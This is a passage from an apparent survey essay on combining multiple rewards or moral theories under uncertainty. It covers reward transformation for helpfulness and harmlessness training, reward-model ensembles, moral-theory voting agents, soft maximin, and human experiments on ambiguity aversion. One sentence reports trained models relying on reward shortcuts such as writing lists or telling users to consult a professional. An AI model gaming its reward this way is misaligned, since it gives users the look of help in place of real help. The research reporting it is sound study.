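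Wang and colleagues tested the curve and the reference separately. Subtracting the reference without a curve made no difference, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. Using the curve with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than the raw reward. The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 0 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another.

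The reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that." The reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled answers. When the two rewards were combined, the helpfulness reference was lowered to the median or the 75th percentile, depending on the method.

They did not weight the transformed rewards, because the reference already has a similar effect. A lower reference makes a reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other one. At a distance x above the reference, the slope of the curve is σ(−x) and the measure of caution used earlier, −φ″/φ′, is σ(x), so the two always add up to 1. For an answer 1 point above the reference, the slope is 0.27 and the caution is 0.73. If the designer lowers the reference by 2 points, the slope falls to 0.05 and the caution rises to 0.95. Moving the reference to change a reward's influence on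 training therefore also changes the caution about that reward.

Multiplying the transformed reward by a weight would change only its influence on the sum, but the sum would then no longer be the logarithm of the chance of being good on everything. A reward difference of 1 always corresponds to the same odds of preferring one answer, which gives the rewards a sort of common scale. However, that scale measures how reliably people prefer one answer to another, which need not match how much the difference matters.

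Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, and compared the transformed sum with the best-performing weighted sum of raw rewards. The transformed sum did better both when they trained the model with reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of up to 191 answers. It also balanced the two rewards more evenly. When they trained for one property at a time, transforming the reward led to fewer very bad answers and less reliance on shortcuts, such as writing lists or telling users to consult a professional.

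This is partly because the curve applies to each answer before averaging, so it discourages uneven quality across prompts as well as answers that do well on one property and badly on the other.

### Ensembles of reward models

Helpfulness and harmlessness are different goals, whereas the reward models in an ensemble all estimate the same reward, so an ensemble is closer to a set of candidate objectives. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten identical reward models on the same data and compared their scores on a scale of 1 to 20. In four sets of conversations and tasks, the median variance in the score of a good answer was between 3.8 and 5.2, or a standard deviation of about 2.

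Much of this disagreement was about the zero point, because some models gave higher scores overall than others. The difference between the scores of a good and a bad answer varied much less between models, with an average variance of 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning.

This matters for the two simplest cautious rules, which take the lowest score in the ensemble or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Both depend on zero points, as in the example with three options. If the zero points are uneven, taking the lowest score can amount to little more than using the model that generally gives the lowest scores.

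Banerjee and colleagues divide by the variance instead of subtracting it. For each prompt, they subtract a variance-weighted average reward from every answer's reward, then divide by that answer's variance. Adding a constant to every reward therefore has no effect. Unlike with a variance penalty, the unit of reward doesn't matter either, because doubling every reward halves every result.

The paper defines risk as the chance that the trained model scores lower than the starting model on the true reward. It proves that weighting by the inverse of the variance minimises this chance if errors in the reward are normally distributed, training makes only small changes, and the method of limiting those changes matches the weighting. The practical algorithm uses an approximation. In the paper's first example, a choice among three actions, ignoring the variance led to a worse policy 39% of the time,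 compared with 0.15% when accounting for it.

For language models, a separate reward model trained on human judgements stood in for the true reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the average of a 20-member ensemble ended up worse than it started in 28% to 64% of cases, depending on the limit on how far training could move it. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the average, a method from Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023), gave almost the same results, at 27% to 62%. Dividing by the variance reduced the figure to between 5% and 7%. The gains on a smaller Pythia model were modest, and there was no gain under one of the tighter limits.

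This may not be caution in the sense of a concave φ, since a risk-neutral agent should also distrust a noisy score. If rewards normally have a variance of 1 around their average, and a reading with an error variance of 3 comes out 4 points above that average, the agent should expect the true reward to be only 1 point above it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better beliefs. The method also has no separate setting for caution, because dividing by the variance determines both how much an answer's score counts and how strongly the model avoids uncertain answers. Since all the members learn from the same data, their disagreement doesn't reveal the mistakes they share.

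### Agents that vote between moral theories

Before most of this work on language models, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained agents to act on several moral theories. In their 2021 conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, they proposed "proportional say", the principle that a theory's influence should be proportional to the agent's credence in it, regardless of the scale of the theory's values. Each theory gets the same budget of votes, and the agent multiplies those votes by its credence in the theory.

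Giving each version of a theory its own voting budget could distort the result. Say each budget equals the credence in that version, and casting n votes uses n² of the budget. Deontology with a credence of 0.4 then gets √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and utilitarianism with 0.6 gets 0.77, so utilitarianism wins. Splitting deontology into two versions that agree about the case, each with a credence of 0.2, raises their combined vote to 0.89, so deontology wins.

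In Nash voting, which is named after Nash's equilibrium and not his bargaining rule, each theory is a separate learner that chooses how to use its budget to vote for or against actions during the episode. Variance voting removes this choice and sets the votes by dividing each theory's values by their spread across actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. Ecoffet and Lehman show that Nash voting becomes variance voting if the sequence of states is fixed, the theories have to vote in proportion to their real preferences, and each vote uses up budget equal to its square.

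They tested both in small grid versions of the trolley problem. In the simplest, a trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Utilitarianism scores doing nothing −X and diverting the trolley −1, while deontology scores them 0 and −1. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won whatever X was, because all of each theory's votes went to the action it scored higher. When the agent faced two such problems in a row, with unknown stakes in the second, some of the theories' votes were saved and the stakes began to affect the result.

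In another version, the agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people or push a large man in front of it. Diverting the trolley is a compromise, since it scores −2 under utilitarianism, compared with −1 for pushing, and −1 under deontology, compared with −4 for pushing. Nash voting almost never chose to divert. Variance voting did when the credences in the two theories were fairly close, and it also responded to the stakes in the first problem.

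Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. An agent following either theory alone would never choose this action, but it greatly increased the spread of utilitarian values, so the variance-voting agent did nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. Nash voting was unaffected. Considering only the moment of choice, with X spread evenly from 1 to 10 as in training, we estimate that to divert a trolley heading for five people, the variance-voting agent needs about 57% credence in utilitarianism without the doomsday action and 89% with it.

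Random dictatorship, where the agent picks one theory with probability equal to its credence in that theory and follows it, is even worse. If the agent picks again at every step and a theory with 0.1% credence favours the doomsday action, the agent has a 63% chance of taking that action within 1,000 steps.

Neither variance voting nor Nash voting includes a curve to represent risk attitude. Variance voting found the compromise by adding up linear values, which works when a middle option is good enough. The designer can change the credences, but the agent stays risk-neutral whatever they are, and the designer can't make it more cautious about which theory is correct. The experiments used only one training run per variant, and Nash voting was often unstable.

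### Soft maximin and changes of scale

GDPO, MO-GRPO and variance voting change the normalisation without a deliberate curve, and Wang and colleagues' separate tests changed the curve and zero point but not the unit. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, varied both the curve and the unit. They wanted a compromise between adding up objectives and maximising the lowest one. Their most successful curve, which they call SFELLA, is

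f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The agent estimates each objective's future total, applies a curve to each estimate, and adds the results. The curve's zero point represents taking no action. Each additional unit of loss counts for more than the last, while each additional unit of gain counts for less but always adds something.

The four grid environments each had a performance reward and an alignment reward that penalised side effects, such as leaving a broken bottle on the floor or a door open. A separate score combined the two. At the original scale, SFELLA scored higher during learning in three of the four environments than an older rule that first brings alignment up to a threshold and then maximises performance. After training, the older rule and the best of the new curves differed little.

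The formula includes a scale factor for each objective, but Smith and colleagues left these at 1 and instead multiplied one reward at a time by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, which is mathematically the same. They did this to test how sensitive each rule was to scale, but the results also show how much of the curve's advantage a change of units can reproduce. The table gives average scores during learning, with the best of the nine scales for each rule.

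| Environment | Straight line, original scale | Straight line, best scale | SFELLA, original scale | SFELLA, best scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48 | 6.05 | 6.54 | 6.54 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 28.77 | 27.99 | 28.74 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 5.75 | 4.38 | 8.29 |
| Sokoban (pushing a box) | −14.97 | 10.86 | −10.29 | 10.92 |

At the original scale, the curve looks very useful in three environments. With the best scale for each rule, it has a clear advantage only in Doors. Elsewhere it helped mostly by giving more weight to alignment, which a larger scale factor would have done without a curve. Choosing the best scale after seeing the scores makes both rules look better than they are, but comparing them at a single scale mixes the effect of the curve with the effect of the units.

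Two of the settings isolate the effect of the curve. Multiplying alignment by 10 and dividing performance by 10 give the same exchange rate between the rewards, but every number is ten times as large in the first case. This makes no difference to a linear agent, which scored 5.61 and 5.43 with breakable bottles and −14.95 both times in Sokoban. Larger numbers make SFELLA's function more sharply curved, and therefore make the agent more cautious. The extra caution lowered its score with breakable bottles from 6.43 to 4.44 and raised it in Sokoban from 5.97 to 10.92.

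Smith and colleagues also applied the curve to each step's reward instead of to the estimated total. SFELLA then lost its advantage with breakable bottles and performed much worse than the threshold rule in Doors. They point out that a curve on each step's reward reacts much more strongly to an occasional large penalty than to a regular small one, so the same function and scale factors produced a different kind of caution.

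## Can the two attitudes be told apart from behaviour?

Smith and colleagues could vary the curve and the scale factors separately because they had programmed both. Someone who sees only an agent's choices has to infer the four kinds of settings in the formula for V(a): credences, scale factors, zero points and the curve φ.

### What choices reveal

The attitude to outcome uncertainty is the easiest setting to test. An agent that follows the formula is indifferent between a sure 4 on both candidates and a coin toss for 8 or 0 on both, while one that takes the square root of each run's total prefers the sure 4. But when all the candidates rank the options the same way, an observer can't learn anything about φ, the credences or the scale factors from the choice, because any increasing φ and any positive weights give that same ranking.

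Now suppose the outcomes are certain and the candidates disagree. An observer sees the agent choose C, which scores (4, 4), over A, which scores (10, 0). The agent may be cautious, since the square-root agent makes the same choice. The choice may also result from the units used for the candidates' scores. A straight-line agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 that applies a scale factor of 3 to the second candidate's scores values C at 7.2 and A at 6.

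If the agent also chooses C over B, which scores (0, 10), the observer can rule out a straight line, because C never ranks first under one. Many other settings still predict both choices. The table shows four, all with zero points at 0.

| Credences | Scale factors | Curve | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 1 | Square root | 1.90 | 1.26 | **2.00** |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.25 and 1 | Square root | 2.37 | 1.58 | **2.50** |
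| 0.4 and 0.6 | 5.06 and 1 | Square root | 2.85 | 1.90 | **3.00** |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 1 | Exponential, α = 0.2 | −0.481 | −0.654 | **−0.449** |

The three square-root agents make the same choice from any set of options, even though one thinks the first candidate is more likely to be correct and another thinks the second is. Their choices match because their values differ only by a constant factor. The exponential agent is easier to identify, because it chooses (5, 5) over (100, 0), while the square-root agents choose (100, 0).

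How much the observer can recover from a long enough record of choices depends on the curve. The next table assumes that the observer knows which type of curve the agent uses and that the agent uses the same one for every candidate.

| Curve | What choices reveal | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | The ratio of the weights p_i s_i | How each weight divides into credence and scale factor |
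| Power, x^γ | γ, the zero points and the ratio of the weights p_i s_i^γ | How each weight divides into credence and scale factor |
| Exponential, −e^(−αx) | α s_i for each candidate and the ratio of the weights p_i e^(α s_i z_i) | How each weight divides into credence and zero point, and how α s_i divides into α and s_i |
| Logarithm | The credences and zero points | The scale factors, which have no effect |

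The logarithm seems to solve the problem only if the observer already knows that φ is a logarithm. If φ could be any increasing curve, any credences above zero will fit the choices. The observer can set the zero points so that the two candidates' scores fall on different parts of φ, then make φ steeper where the credence is lower.

### Using evidence and lotteries

Evidence about which candidate is correct changes only the credences, so an observer can use it to measure the curve. Suppose a square-root agent narrowly prefers A to C, and the observer gradually gives it evidence for the second candidate. The agent switches to C when the first candidate's weight falls below 1.72 times the second's, and to B when the second's weight exceeds 1.72 times the first's. Between the two switches, the evidence must therefore favour the second candidate by a factor of 1.72 squared, or about 3.

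This factor depends on the agent's curve but not on its initial credences or scale factors. A more cautious agent with an exponent of 0.25 needs a factor of about 15, while a straight-line agent goes directly from A to B. The exponential agent in the first table needs a factor of about 3.1, so the test measures how much the curve bends between 0 and 10 but reveals little about its exact form. The observer also has to know how strong the agent thinks the evidence is.

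Evidence still doesn't separate an agent's credences from its scale factors, and neither does offering to sell the agent that evidence. A straight-line agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will pay the same price to learn which candidate is correct whether those weights come from its credences or its scale factors, because learning this raises the expected value from 6 to 10 in both cases. Denti and Pomatto's method for recovering credences from ordinary choices assumes that the agent has a single utility function, so it doesn't apply here.

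Knowing the credences would help the observer. Suppose Alice tells her robot that she will draw lots to decide which of two reward functions it should serve, and that the first has a chance q of winning. The robot must choose between A, B and C before the draw. As q rises, the robot switches from C to A at 0.63 with the settings in the top row of the first table, at 0.53 with those in the second row and at 0.43 with those in the third. Once the observer has measured the curve, they can work out the ratio of the scale factors from the switching point. They can then infer the robot's own credences from the choices it makes when relying on them.

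Alice can also test whether the curve applies across candidates or within each one. If she announces that the first reward function is correct, a robot that follows the formula will take an even chance of 10 or 0 over a sure 4. If it takes the sure 4, the curve applies to outcomes within that candidate, and the observer can't tell whether it expresses caution or value, as with Hansson's gambler and the bookseller. The observer also can't learn why the scale factors are what they are. A factor of 2.25 might reflect a belief that more is at stake under the first candidate, or a rule that gives the candidates equal influence.

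Nobody can draw lots to decide whether utilitarianism is correct. Even where lots are possible, the method assumes that the agent treats its own doubt about which candidate is correct as it would treat a known chance that a candidate will count.

### Do people treat known and unknown odds alike?

Economists have tested a similar assumption on people, using urns instead of objectives. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked 142 people to price bets on four urns, each containing ten balls that could be red or black:

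- Urn 1 had five balls of each colour.
- Urn 2 had an unknown mixture, as in Ellsberg's paradox.
- Urn 3 had between 0 and 10 red balls, and a random draw made each number equally likely.
- Urn 4 was equally likely to be all red or all black.

Participants chose a colour for each urn and stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A correct bet paid 2 Canadian dollars to 104 participants and 20 to the other 38. In the larger group, the average prices were $1.06 for urn 1, $0.88 for urn 2, $0.93 for urn 3 and $0.95 for urn 4.

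Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give a one-half chance of winning, so someone who multiplies the probabilities correctly should price them equally. Economists call this reducing compound lotteries. Only 23 participants priced the three urns equally, and 22 of them also gave urn 2 the same price as urn 1, which means they were neutral about ambiguity. If reducing compound lotteries and being neutral about ambiguity were unrelated, only four or five people would have done both. Of the 119 who didn't reduce compound lotteries, 113 were not neutral about ambiguity. Seventeen people priced every bet at half the prize. They account for a substantial part of the link, but the link remained strong without them.

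This gives some support to using known lotteries to measure φ, but φ describes only some of the participants. If φ is a square root and also applies to known lotteries, urn 3 is as good as a known 41.7% chance of winning and urn 4 is as good as a 25% chance. Prices should therefore fall from urn 1 to urn 3 to urn 4. Halevy assigned 58 people to a group whose prices fell or rose in this order, and another 58 to a group who valued urn 4 about the same as urn 1 but urn 3 differently. No strictly concave φ fits the second group. The division is approximate, because 47 people's prices fitted none of the theories exactly and Halevy matched them to the closest one.

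Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found a weaker link in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (2015). They tested 115 students with bets that paid €50 or nothing. A participant filled the ambiguous urn by drawing two balls, without seeing them, from a bag with an unknown mixture of red and black. One of the known lotteries used a similar procedure, but participants could see the balls in the first urn.

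| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced compound lotteries but were not neutral about ambiguity | 1 of 23 | 4 of 17 |
| Were neutral about ambiguity but did not reduce compound lotteries | 6 of 28 | 17 of 30 |

The difference in the first row depends on very few people and is less reliable than the one in the second row. In the second study, all four people in the first row were advanced engineering students. The engineers as a group reduced compound lotteries about as often as the other students, but a smaller share of them were neutral about ambiguity (20% against 37.5%).

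The strength of the link between ambiguity aversion and failure to multiply probabilities matters for whether ambiguity aversion is rational. If ambiguity aversion always came with that failure, anyone who considered the failure irrational would have to consider ambiguity aversion irrational too. Abdellaoui and colleagues argue that a weaker link leaves room to judge the two separately.

Another study, with 94 students, varied the chance of winning. On average, the students valued compound lotteries €0.36 less than simple ones when the chance was 1/12, €1.20 less when it was 1/2 and €2.23 less when it was 11/12. An observer who used only 1/2 chances would miss this pattern.

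*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) tested students and policy makers, and found that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound uncertainty were much more closely related when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective than when it had known odds. Most participants reduced compound lotteries with known odds if the probabilities were simple enough. This is a problem for the test with Alice's lots, because a person's curve might be a straight line for the lots even if they are cautious about their own doubts. The observer would have to measure the curve separately for each.

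### Caution and concern for equality

When the candidate objectives are different people's preferences, the observer also has to separate risk aversion from inequality aversion. Economists often use the first as a measure of the second, reasoning that someone who doesn't know their place in a society faces its incomes as a lottery. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*, measured both attitudes by asking people to choose between imagined societies and between lotteries.

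The median relative risk aversion in the experiment was between 2 and 3. At 2, an even chance of $20,000 or $60,000 is as good as a sure $30,000, and at 3 it is as good as about $26,800. A square-root curve has a relative risk aversion of 0.5, which makes the same gamble as good as a sure $37,300.

Most people were also willing to pay to live in a more equal society. This suggests that they care about inequality for reasons other than risk, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve think they should. Some may have had selfish reasons, though, such as expecting less crime. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality. Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Ramos (2019) add that the more risk-averse people in this experiment tended to be more averse to inequality. If the two attitudes usually occur together, researchers who measure only one can easily mistake it for the other.

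Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared people's judgments with two rules. One adds up the benefits to each group, and the other multiplies them, as Nash's bargaining rule does. Adults in the United States imagined that a health department was considering three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and had to pick the "best compromise". In one case, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The uneven proposal has the larger sum ($203 against $153), but the even one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

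Each of the four conditions had 102 people. Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts that represented the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. When the rules disagreed, 116 of the 216 responses without charts matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Random guessing would give 72 for each. In the conditions with charts, between 145 and 165 responses matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. People also preferred maximising the product to maximising the smallest benefit. When the sum and the product agreed, only 56 of 132 responses without charts picked the option that both favoured, so the results with charts are probably more reliable.

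This design could not separate caution from fairness. The outcomes were certain, so participants never chose between gambles. They might have preferred $51 for everyone because they thought the uneven proposal was unfair, because the first $50 helps a group more than the next $50, or because they imagined belonging to a random group and didn't want to risk getting only $1. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged them to choose the even proposal.

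Two further questions would help. Participants could choose between a sure $51 for themselves and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of $101 and a 1/3 chance of $1. If they take the gamble but still prefer the even proposal for the groups, neither caution nor the diminishing value of money can easily explain their preference for the even proposal. They could also consider a lottery to decide which group gets only $1. Each group would then receive about $67.67 on average, so someone who cares only about equal prospects should prefer the lottery, while someone who cares about equal outcomes should still prefer $51 for everyone.

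The example also doesn't show that people use a logarithm, since the sum of square roots is also higher for the even proposal, at 21.4 versus 21.1. The result also depends on the zero point. If every group already had $100 of other savings and participants counted those too, the uneven proposal would have the larger product. A better test of the Nash rule would use groups whose benefits come in different units, because the rule's distinctive feature is that units don't affect its ranking.

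Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to GPT-4, which also favoured the product when the two rules disagreed. But when the rules agreed and the outcomes were limited to 1, 51 and 101, it chose the shared answer more often than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. So when GPT-4 favoured the product, it may have been using some other method to choose.

### Experiments on moral uncertainty

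Psychologists who study moral dilemmas face a similar problem. Guzmán and colleagues (2022) gave people dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others, and participants often chose intermediate options. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, points out that these people may have thought the compromise was best or may have been unsure which extreme was right. The usual methods can't distinguish these explanations because they estimate a single weight for each moral reason. That weight combines how sure a person is of the reason with how important they think it is, much as p_i s_i combines credence with a scale factor.

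Another approach is to ask people directly about their uncertainty. Theisen and Germar (2024), in *Uncertain facts or uncertain values?*, asked 265 people to describe a moral question they were unsure about and rate different aspects of their uncertainty. The answers separated into lack of information, unclear consequences and uncertainty about values. Another 402 people then each rated eight scenarios. Making the consequences less certain mainly affected ratings of lack of information and unclear consequences, while adding a conflict between values mainly affected ratings of uncertainty about values.

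People can therefore report the two kinds of uncertainty separately, at least to some extent. But these ratings measure how unsure they are, not their credence in each moral theory. In more than two thirds of responses in another of Theisen's studies, people treated moral uncertainty as uncertainty about their own values or those of their culture. Asking such people for their credence that utilitarianism is correct may not produce a meaningful number.

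Theisen, Germar and Funke (2020), in *Ethical decision-making under empirical and moral uncertainty*, planned a more direct test with 200 undergraduates. They proposed that people judge an action by multiplying their credence in each moral position by the value that position gives the action, and adding the results. In a follow-up plan, *Taking moral uncertainty into account* (2021), they reported that the first study's data suggested an interaction between credence in consequentialism and the degree of moral uncertainty, which they wanted to replicate. A design that measured credence and value separately could detect a curve. For a straight-line agent, doubling the value a position gives an action has the same effect as doubling the credence in that position. For a square-root agent, doubling the value increases the position's contribution by only 41%.

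*Charitable Giving under Normative Uncertainty* (Costa-Gomes and Schoenegger, 2023) studies how moral advice from experts affects donations. Since advice can change people's credences, the study is close to the evidence test described above. To measure a curve this way, an experimenter would also need to know how much each person trusts the experts.

### From people to artificial agents

These experiments show that many people are averse to ambiguity, that these people are often averse to compound lotteries too, and that people favour even distributions when asked for a compromise. A designer could use the results to predict which decisions people would find acceptable, but the results don't establish that an artificial agent should have the same attitudes.

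People may not endorse these attitudes on reflection. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite later work by Halevy in which only 20–30% of participants were still non-neutral about ambiguity after learning to reduce compound lotteries. An agent that copied people's first choices could therefore learn an attitude that many of them would abandon after a short lesson. The urn experiments also cannot provide scale factors for candidate objectives, because every bet paid money, and a dollar is worth the same whatever the urn contains.

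A designer can return an artificial agent to an earlier state, give it different evidence and offer it the same choice again, which would be impossible with a person. This could help with agents like those of Grau-Moya and colleagues, whose caution might be a learned belief that unfamiliar situations turn out badly. If so, enough evidence to the contrary should remove the caution. If the agent still avoids unfamiliar options after its forecasts have become accurate, the caution is more likely to be part of its attitude to uncertainty.
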